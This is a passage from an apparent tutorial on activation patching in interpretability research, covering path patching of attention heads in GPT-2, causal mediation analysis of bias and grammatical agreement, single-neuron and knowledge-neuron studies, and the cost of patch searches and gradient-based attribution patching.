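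These heads put about half of their attention (0.51) on the second mention of the subject, S2. They could be moving either the subject's name or the position where it first occurred. The name-swapped prompts that lowered the logit difference to −0.99 invert only the position information. Wang and colleagues also patched in the four heads' outputs from sentences that changed the information about the name, or about both the name and the position. In the table, "inverted" means the signal points to the other name.

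| Signal about the name itself | Signal about position unchanged | Signal about position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are mean logit differences. The formula $2.31p + 0.99t$ fits them with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference, where $p$ is 1 or −1 for the position signal and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the name signal. Both signals affect the logit difference, and the position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

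Wang and colleagues then asked where the S-inhibition heads get this information. Patching the connections to their values had the largest effect, patching those to their keys had some effect, and patching those to their queries had no significant effect. Four heads at S2 influenced the values. Two of them attend to the first mention of the subject, and two attend to the token after it. The second pair are induction heads, which look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Their keys depend on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token.

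The whole circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they also searched for sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, and for some sets the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit lacks something that the model can use.

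### What ordinary head patches miss

Zhang and Nanda changed S2 and patched one head's output at a time, at all positions. With the logit difference as the measure, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Each S-inhibition head influences all the name movers at once, which is probably why these heads were easier to find. Every head they found with this setup was already in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

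Ordinary patches also let later heads compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, and head 10.7, which normally reduces the logit difference, began to increase it. Wang and colleagues called eight of the replacement heads backup name movers. Not all of these had copied the right name before the removal, and one had mostly attended to the subject's first mention and copied that.

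The direct effect of the name movers is large because path patching holds the other heads fixed. Their total effect, which includes how the rest of the model responds, is small. The direct effect measures what a head writes in an ordinary run, while the total effect of removing it measures how much the model depends on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads are due to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

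### Connections as the unit

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from one sender and one receiver to any set of paths through a network. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, in which each layer adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat these as four separate inputs, so each path can have its own value. This amounts to copying $f_0$ once for each place that uses its output.

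Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(y) = y^2$, with $x = 1$ in the base run and $x = 2$ in the source run. The first layer then outputs 2 in the base run and 4 in the source run.

| Patch of the first layer's output | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(2+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 12 |
| Only on its direct path to the output | $(2+1)^2 + 4 + 1$ | 14 |
| Only on its path into the second layer | $(4+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 28 |
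| On both paths | $(4+1)^2 + 4 + 1$ | 30 |

An ordinary patch gives a change of 18. Path patching shows that 2 of this comes from the direct path and 16 from what the second layer does with the first layer's output. These effects add up to 18 because the paths meet only in a sum at the end. If the paths met inside another nonlinear layer, the effects might not add up to the total change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reverse the test used by Wang and colleagues, who patched one connection and looked for a change. They list the paths they think matter, feed the source input into all the others, and check that the output stays the same. Any change is an effect that the listed paths don't account for.

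One test used induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps predict "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and marks "athan" as preceded by "N". The induction head's query at the second "N" matches this mark in the key, and the value copies "athan". This explanation includes a separate claim about each of the induction head's inputs: the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value only on the token to copy.

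Each claim scores 100% if the patched model's loss, its prediction error, equals the original model's at every token, and 0% if the patched model does as badly as when all the paths through the induction heads get the wrong input. The value claim scored 64.1%, the key claim about 53% and the query claim 48.7%. All three together scored only 28.2%.

Allowing queries and values to depend on first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised those two scores to 72.6% and 86.2%. Letting keys and queries depend on the last three tokens also helped. The researchers then examined the remaining errors and found that one of the two heads also raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared, whatever came before them. Adding paths for this effect brought the combined score to 73.5%. The standard explanation describes a real mechanism but leaves out much of what these heads do, and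 patching the whole head output would not have revealed which part was missing.

A high score still doesn't mean that the list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. A list of just over half of them would score 100%, because their agreement decides the outcome. There are also far too many possible paths to test by hand. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to search over connections automatically.

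### Keys and values in two copying tasks

The name task needed a different input at each step. In a much smaller setting, one can patch every input and compare the results. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck et al., 2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of five letters. Each prompt has four labeled strings, such as "kqzbn:k", and a fifth, unlabeled string. The label is the string's first letter in some prompts and its last letter in others, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples.

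The balanced models trained on both rules equally often throughout, while the imbalanced models trained mostly on the last-letter rule at first and on an equal mix later. In the base prompts, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the example labels with those of the other rule, so the models followed the wrong rule. They then patched in parts of layer 2 from the run with the original labels and measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored.

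| Patched in layer 2 | Balanced, first letter | Balanced, last letter | Imbalanced, first letter | Imbalanced, last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keys | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Values | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the MLP layer | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

In the balanced models, patching the keys produces nearly all of the effect. This makes sense if the values mostly contain the letters, which are the same in both runs, while the example labels determine which letter of the last string the heads attend to. Patching the queries had zero effect, and adding them to any other patch changed nothing, probably because the query at the last position is almost the same in both runs. The heads may therefore still need their queries.

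In the imbalanced models, patching keys alone recovers 39% for the last-letter rule and patching values alone recovers 19%, but patching both recovers everything, so the sum of the separate effects badly underestimates the joint effect. These models also don't need layer 2 attention for this rule. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced its output with an average, accuracy on the last-letter rule stayed at 99.1%, while accuracy on the first-letter rule fell to about 2%. They explain that layer 1 already supplies the last letter to the MLP layer, so layer 2 attention can produce the answer but isn't necessary.

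These figures are averages over training runs that differ a lot. The 39% for keys has a standard deviation of 34 points. Only 22 of 100 balanced models learned to handle new strings, and the analysis excludes models that failed to.

### Shared keys and values, and the choice of positions

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Gemma 2-2B has 8 query heads per layer but 4 sets of keys and values. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B have 32 query heads and 8 sets. Patching one set of keys in Llama therefore changes four heads at once, and the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

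Queries, patterns and $z$ vectors still belong to single heads. Melissa Wessel patches $z$ for this reason in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. TransformerLens, the library she used, makes a separate copy of the key and value matrices for each query head, so one can patch them one head at a time. But patching just one copy gives the heads in a group different keys, which can't happen in the original model.

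Patching a query, pattern or $z$ vector at one position changes the head's output only at that position, while patching a key or value at position $j$ can change the output at $j$ and at every later position. To test whether the last token needs what a head reads from S2, one can use the patched S2 value only when computing the head's output at the last token, since other tokens may also read that value.

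Patching a head's output at all positions at once removes the need to choose a position, and works well enough as a first search. But the effect may come from a position the researcher never considered, and a head that does different things at different positions gets a single score. Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by patching heads at the last token when they looked for name movers, and at S2 when they looked for the heads that detect the repetition.

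### Controls for patches of many heads

Wessel studied models that complete three-token patterns made of arbitrary words. The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. Yang and colleagues had earlier found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads act at the third token of each example and represent that token's role in the pattern. At the last position, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the token that fills it.

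Gemma 2-2B gets 99% of these prompts right after ten examples but does poorly after one. Wessel copied the outputs of the relevant heads from ten-example prompts into prompts with one example or none. The matched source prompts used the same rule and ended with the same tokens as the base prompts. The table gives the accuracy on the ABA rule.

| Heads patched | Gemma, no examples | Gemma, one example | Llama 3.1-8B, one example |
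|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 16.5% | 59.5% |
| Abstraction | – | 19.5% | 82.0% |
| Induction | 31.0% | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| Induction, source with other tokens | 23.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Retrieval | 17.5% | 67.0% | 84.5% |
| All three groups | 56.0% | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| Random other heads | 0.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |

A prompt without examples has no third token at which to patch the abstraction heads. Patching the other two groups, which total 16 of Gemma's 208 heads, raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The same prompt produced different answers depending on whether the patch came from an ABA or ABB source.

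A matched source prompt has the same correct answer as the base prompt, so the patch may simply copy the answer. Wessel argues against this because copying would bring accuracy up to the 99% that Gemma reaches with ten examples. This isn't very convincing, because a few heads could supply the answer too weakly to change the model's output. The source prompts with other tokens are better evidence against copying, because they follow the same rule but share no tokens with the base prompt, so they can't supply its answer. In Gemma with one example, patching the induction heads from these prompts still gave 69% of the gain from matched prompts, and in Llama it gave all of it. Wessel used this control only for the induction heads, so the retrieval heads may still be copying the answer.

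Patching the same number of random heads outside the circuit serves as a control. In Gemma with one example, this lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 9%. In Llama, it raised accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%, so about 7 of the 23.5 points that Llama gained from patching the induction heads might have come from patching almost any heads.

Even with all three groups patched, Gemma's accuracy with one example stays below its accuracy with ten. Wessel had selected the heads by patching between prompts that differed in the rule or in the answer token. Her search for the abstraction and induction groups would have missed heads that do the same thing under both rules, and she thinks this probably accounts for the remaining gap.

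## Patching single neurons

A neuron is a much smaller unit than an attention head, because its activation is a single number. To patch neuron $k$ of an MLP layer at one token position, researchers overwrite its activation $a_k$ in the base run with the value from the source run. This activation multiplies one column of $W_{out}$, written $w_k$ here, so the patch changes the layer's output by

$$(a_{k,s} - a_{k,b})\, w_k$$

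Patching this neuron always moves the residual stream along the same line, and the two prompts determine only how far and which way. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, and patching each of them at all 16 tokens of the sentence about Mary and John would take 589,824 runs. Researchers therefore tend to patch neurons at a single token or estimate their effects from gradients.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

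Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied a framework from statistics to this kind of experiment. If a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects the disease being treated, then part of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator, and the rest bypasses it. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and any internal unit can be the mediator.

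Vig and colleagues use the example prompt "The nurse said that", after which the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. They measure gender bias by the ratio $y$ of the probability of "he" to that of "she", which is 0.14 here. Their source prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", a change they call set-gender. With that prompt, the probability of "he" is 31.5% and that of "she" is 2.4%, so the ratio is 13.1.

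For any unit, we can now define three effects. Each is the ratio $y$ in a particular run, divided by 0.14, minus 1.

| Effect | Prompt in the run | Prompt that supplies the unit's value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | "man" | "man" |
| Indirect | "nurse" | "man" |
| Direct | "man" | "nurse" |

The total effect is $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. An ordinary activation patch measures the indirect effect, and a patch in the opposite direction measures the direct effect. "Direct" here means the influence of the input that doesn't pass through the unit, which differs from its meaning in path patching.

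The total effect measures more than bias. A model with no preference after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1 for that prompt, but it should still prefer "he" after "The man said that". If its ratio for "man" were the same 13.1, its total effect would be about 12.

The ratio also makes small effects look smaller than they are. It is the exponential of the logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. A patch that doubles the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 has an indirect effect of 1, about 1% of the total effect. On the logit scale, the same patch produces 15% of the total change. If seven units each double the ratio independently, their separate effects sum to 7, but patching them all together has an effect of 127.

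### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. For the neuron experiments, they combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect ranged from 97 to 225 across the five models. In GPT-2 small it was 112, compared with 0.12 in a version of the same model with random weights. The effect in the trained GPT-2 small was much larger for stereotypically female professions (129) than for stereotypically male ones (15).

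Vig and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of the hidden state after each layer, so they patched coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, at the profession word. In GPT-2 small, patching the strongest 4% of these coordinates together had as large an effect as patching all of them, and 57% of this group came from the embedding and the first layer. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, repeated the analysis after applying two methods meant to reduce gender bias, and found the largest changes in the embedding and the first layer.

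The 4% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The embedding and the outputs of the 12 layers have 768 coordinates each, or 9,984 in all, so 4% is about 400. But the two prompts differ only in the profession word, so patching all 768 coordinates of that word's embedding must produce the total effect. Those 768 are 7.7% of all the coordinates, so the search found a group only about half the size of one that was certain to work.

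Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect of patching everything. If many small effects with sum $S$ acted independently on the logits, their joint effect would be about $e^S - 1$. The middle column below gives this rough estimate.

| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect if independent | Actual joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6.8 | 900 | 130.9 |
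| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 54 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 17 | 225.2 |

They concluded that neurons work synergistically, amplifying each other's effects. The calculation suggests that the ratio scale explains part of the gap, but not all of it in four of the five models. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over prompts with very different effects, and because the sum counts a signal again at every layer it passes through.

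For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" in the source prompt and patched each head's attention pattern at that last word. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

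The sum of the heads' separate effects was within 11.3% of their joint effect, so Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently. But the total effect on these prompts was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and effects this small are nearly additive even if they combine by multiplication. For example, two patches that each multiply the ratio by 1.1 raise it by 21% together, close to the 20% that addition would give. The contrast between heads and neurons may therefore be largely due to the size of the effects.

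### Subject-verb agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same analysis to grammar. Their prompts end just before a verb, as in "The mother behind the cars", where the next word should be "approves", not "approve". The source prompt switches the subject between singular and plural. They used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each.

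When the verb directly followed the subject, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. These figures multiply the model's preference for the correct verb form after a singular subject by its preference after a plural one, so they correspond to a factor of roughly 30 to 70 for each. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the total effect, while a phrase with another noun, such as "behind the cars", lowered it.

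Finlayson and colleagues then patched neurons one at a time and looked at the 5% with the strongest effects in each layer. When the verb directly follows the subject, the effects grow towards the last layers. If even one adverb comes between them, the effects peak at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fall to zero at the top. They take this difference as a sign of two mechanisms. They didn't see it in XLNet, and suggest that XLNet's training on many word orders prevents separate mechanisms from forming.

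The position of the patch could explain much of the pattern in GPT-2. Suppose the patch is at the subject, just as Vig and colleagues patched the profession word. In the adjacent case, the subject is the last token, so a patch there still matters in the last layers. In the other cases, a patch in those layers comes too late to matter, like a late patch at S2 on the name task. This difference would not by itself be evidence of two mechanisms.

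The overlap between structures is better evidence about the neurons. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, similar sentence structures shared more of the neurons with the largest effects than dissimilar ones did. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that different languages also share such neurons in models that predict text from left to right. But in larger models the effects were more spread out, and the strongest neurons in each layer had smaller effects.

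### Why the axes matter

Finlayson and colleagues also count GPT-2 small's neurons as 768 per layer, which is the width of the residual stream. The stream's axes are arbitrary, because we can rotate it without changing the model's outputs. Given a rotation matrix $R$, we replace every residual stream vector $x$ with $Rx$, each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$, and each matrix $W$ that writes to it with $RW$. Since $WR^\top R x = Wx$, every component receives the same input as before. (Layer normalisation needs a matching adjustment.) Each coordinate of the rotated model is a mixture of the original coordinates, so patching coordinate 5 could have a large effect in one model and none in the other.

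Rotating the axes of an MLP's hidden layer changes what the model computes. For example, ReLU, a simple nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ again. Because the result depends on the axes, researchers call them a privileged basis.

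Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of the residual stream multiplied by a linear one. This multiplication also acts on each coordinate separately, so the argument still applies. But the argument doesn't guarantee that training puts one feature on each neuron.

### Features that share neurons

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition can make single-neuron patches fail even when only two neurons are involved.

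Suppose two neurons jointly represent the order of the names, $F$, which is 1 or −1, and some property of the topic, $G$:

$$a_1 = 3 + F + G, \qquad a_2 = 3 + F - G$$

Later components can recover $F$ from the sum of the two activations and $G$ from their difference. Let the logit difference be $3 - 6\max(0, -F)$, which equals 3 unless $F$ is negative. Both $F$ and $G$ are 1 in the base run, and only $F$ changes in the source run, to −1.

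| Patch | $a_1, a_2$ | $F$ | $G$ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First neuron | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second neuron | 5, 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Both neurons | 3, 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Patching either neuron alone has no effect on the answer, but patching both reverses it. Each single patch also changes $G$, although the topic is the same in both runs. If the answer depended on the topic too, a researcher could mistake this side effect for an effect of name order. Copying in the other direction misleadingly suggests that each neuron controls the answer by itself. If we start from the source run and restore either neuron to its base value, $F$ rises to 0 and the logit difference returns to 3.

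Testing every pair isn't practical, because GPT-2 small has about 679 million pairs of neurons, and a feature may involve many more than two.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) nonetheless argued that two to five MLP neurons, typically in the highest layers, store a specific fact such as the capital of Canada. They called these knowledge neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and tests the claim.

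The method gives each neuron a score for a prompt. If $\bar w$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is $w$, the score is

$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\gamma \bar w)\, d\gamma$$

The integral adds up the gradient as the activation grows from zero to its normal value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score equals $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the drop in probability when only this neuron is set to zero. The method then keeps neurons that score highly on a large share of the prompts for the same fact.

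To check their result, Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer fell, while other tokens were largely unaffected. The fall is weak confirmation, since the score already measures nearly the same thing. The small effect on other tokens is more informative, because it suggests the neurons do something fairly specific. Since the test ablates the neurons instead of patching in their values from a second prompt, it can't show whether they distinguish Ottawa from another capital.

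Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "that" would be wrong. The search found one neuron in layer 10 for the singular words "this" and "that", and another in layer 9 for the plural "these" and "those". Grammatical number therefore appears to be as localised as a fact. In this version of the search, the researchers adjust a threshold until two to five neurons remain, so the small number of neurons is partly a result of the procedure.

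Suppressing the neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on which word the model preferred. Niu and colleagues also found that the method picks up superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns help produce certain words in certain contexts.

Whether this counts as knowledge depends partly on how the word is defined. Niu and colleagues expect an edited fact to hold when the sentence is reversed or a word is replaced with a synonym, and Meng and colleagues' weight edits failed these tests. The weak effect on the model's choice is a problem for the claim under any definition, because if a few neurons stored the fact, removing them should usually change the answer. These neurons more likely contribute measurably alongside many others.

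### Small circuits of neurons

Recent evidence is more favourable to neurons when researchers study them in groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separately trained networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once.

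Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence structures to rank the units, and 40 further pairs to test the result. They evaluated each circuit in two ways. For faithfulness, they replaced all units outside the circuit with their average activations and measured how much of the logit difference remained. For what they call completeness, they replaced the units inside the circuit instead. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ that of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ that with all units averaged, then

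$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness is the same fraction with the complement of $C$ in place of $C$. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline for SAEs. These coordinates come after $W_{out}$, in the space of the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons before $W_{out}$ instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, as we would expect if the privileged basis matters in practice.

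SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller, but the difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to a better way of estimating each unit's effect from gradients. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The true share is lower, because the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The ablations cover only MLP neurons, so the 200 account for the MLP layers' contribution but not for that of the attention heads, which move the information. The sentences also come from simple templates.

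In a second experiment, they asked the chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From the 257 neurons their search returned for this question, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

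Scaling only the strongest neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 such questions. So some single neurons have a clear and consistent role. It is harder to say how common they are, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions and left more than 200 others unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

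### Connections between neurons

A circuit also includes the connections between its neurons. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier units determine whether an MLP neuron becomes active. A neuron's input, before the nonlinearity, is a sum over everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\, (w_i \cdot u_s) + b_i$$

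Here $c_s$ is the activation of an earlier unit, $u_s$ is the direction in which it writes, $w_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, $Z$ comes from layer normalisation and $b_i$ is a constant. An earlier unit matters to the neuron if its direction lines up with the neuron's weights and its activation varies a lot. Knittel and Pfister rank the earlier units by the square of $w_i \cdot u_s$ times the variance of $c_s/Z$. They keep the top few percent, replace the rest with their averages, and compare the resulting $z_i$ with the original.

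They did this for every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 5% of the earlier units, they could still rank a case where the neuron was active above one where it was inactive more than 90% of the time in most layers. With a random 25% of the units, they could do so only about 70% to 86% of the time in the middle layers.

They also restricted all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors could build up through the network. Moderate restriction barely changed the model's prediction error on ordinary text. The advantage over keeping the most variable units began to shrink at between 10% and 5% of the units in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen.

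These percentages still represent many units. About 43,000 units precede a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, counting each coordinate of the attention output as one unit, so 5% is more than 2,000. Far fewer are active on any given input, and keeping only the most active 5% of earlier neurons hardly changed the result. Knittel and Pfister note that they tested whether the selected units are sufficient, not whether those units are necessary. A neuron with few important inputs may still respond to several unrelated features.

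Training can reduce this mixing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits in these models often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but sparser weights also make the models less capable.

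## Searching from large units to small ones, and what it costs

Smaller units take many more patches to test. In GPT-2 small, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 15 tokens, counting the marker that many tools add at the start. Testing every unit of one kind takes one patched run per unit, and averaging over prompts multiplies that by the number of prompt pairs.

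| Unit | Runs for one pair | Runs for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | 12 × 15 = 180 | 18,000 |
| Head, all positions together | 144 | 14,400 |
| Head at one position | 2,160 | 216,000 |
| Connection between two components | 32,491 | 3,249,100 |
| Neuron, all positions together | 36,864 | 3,686,400 |
| Neuron at one position | 552,960 | 55,296,000 |

Path patching tests these connections one at a time. Each head's queries, keys and values count as three separate receivers.

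At 100 runs per second, the first row takes three minutes for 100 prompt pairs and the last takes more than six days. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Patching each one for a single pair of prompts would take ten months even at 100 runs per second, a speed that such a large model would hardly reach.

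Some of these runs are unnecessary. If the two prompts differ only at the second "John", we can skip patching the ten tokens before it, which cuts every per-position count to a third.

### Splitting only the units that matter

Testing large units first and splitting only those that have an effect saves many more runs. Suppose the 180 residual stream patches show that two positions matter. Patching the attention output and the MLP output of all 12 layers at these positions takes 48 more runs. If three of the MLP outputs have a clear effect, testing their neurons takes 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 runs. The total is 9,444 runs instead of 552,960, or about 59 times fewer.

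We can reduce the number of runs further by dividing each of the three MLP outputs into 48 blocks of 64 neurons, patching whole blocks, and then patching individual neurons only in the five blocks with the largest effects. This takes 48 + 320 = 368 runs per MLP output and 1,332 runs in total, about 415 times fewer than the full search. Kramár and colleagues point out that larger blocks leave fewer blocks to patch but more neurons to test within each selected block.

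Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) combined several such stages to search over attention heads in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They studied how the numbers of two symbols in a prompt affect the difference between Pythia-410M's logits for two words. They ranked the model's 384 heads by how much each one's output directly changes this logit difference, and kept 192. Interventions on single heads reduced these to 48. They then built a set of up to 12 heads by repeatedly adding the head that most improved the whole set's score. This stage takes at most 510 evaluations, while testing every set of 12 from the 48 heads would take about 70 billion.

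The score adds how much of the effect disappears when the heads are set to zero to how well patching them reproduces it, so its maximum is 2. Joint selection scored a modest 0.015 to 0.169 higher than taking the heads with the largest individual patching effects. The first stage could also discard, before any patching, a head that acts only through later heads, as the S-inhibition heads do on the name task, because such a head writes little that affects the logits directly.

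### When parts cancel

Searching from large to small relies on the large unit showing an effect whenever one of its parts does. This fails when two parts push the output in opposite directions. Here are two units with four parts each, where the numbers are changes in the logit difference and the effects simply add:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Whole unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | +1.5 | −1.4 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
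| Unit B | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 |

A search that discards everything below 0.5 drops unit A and splits unit B. It misses the two largest effects in the table and uses its remaining runs on four small ones.

This happens in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, where head 10.0 copies the right name and head 10.7 works against it. Patching the layer's summed attention output shows only what is left after the two partly cancel. The choice of output measure can also hide heads that work against the right name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the name at S2, measuring the logit difference revealed both of the heads that normally lower it, but measuring the probability of the right name revealed only one.

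It is worth splitting a unit that showed no effect in several situations:

- The effects of the other units fall well short of the total effect, or the residual stream map changes at a layer where no component seems responsible.
- Both logits move a lot when we patch the unit, although their difference does not.
- The effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others. Averaging the absolute effects reveals this, while averaging the signed ones hides it.

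A quick test for cancellation is to patch a random half of the unit's parts. Unit A has four parts, so there are six possible halves. Four of these contain only one of parts 1 and 2, and patching any of the four produces an effect of at least 1.3 in one direction or the other. Trying two or three random halves will usually reveal the cancellation.

If patching a unit has no effect because another unit can replace it, splitting the unit into parts doesn't help. The two units have to be patched together. A part can also have an effect when the whole has none, even if the effects of the parts don't cancel out. This happens with an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, where the patch itself seems to create this difference.

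### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, avoids most of the runs by using gradients. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes as that activation changes slightly. A backward pass, the same computation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives this rate for every activation in the model at once. The estimated effect of a patch is then

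$$\hat\Delta = (h_s - h_b)^\top \nabla_h m$$

where $m$ is the output measure and the gradient comes from the base run. The method needs a forward pass on each prompt to get $h_b$ and $h_s$ and one backward pass to get the gradients. For 100 prompt pairs, that is 200 forward and 100 backward passes for all the units in GPT-2 small, compared with 55 million patched runs for the neurons alone.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the base value to the source value. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, so that the weight on the first is

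$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is the difference between the two attention scores. Let $x$ be 5 in the base run and −1 in the source run. The weight then falls from 0.993 to 0.269, a change of −0.724. But at $x = 5$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of only 0.0066, so the estimated change is −6 × 0.0066, or about −0.040. That is an eighteenth of the true change. Copying in the other direction gives the opposite error. The slope at −1 is 0.197, and the estimate of +1.18 would bring the weight to 1.45, although a weight can't exceed 1.

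Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work best for heads and neurons, because replacing a whole layer changes more at once and is less likely to have a linear effect. They suggest ordinary patching for layers, which is practical because there are few of them.

### AtP\* and its two corrections

When attribution patching ranks a unit highly, a researcher can check the result by patching that unit, so false positives add a few extra runs at most. False negatives are a bigger problem because nobody checks the units at the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two common causes of false negatives and developed a version of the method, AtP\*, that corrects for both.

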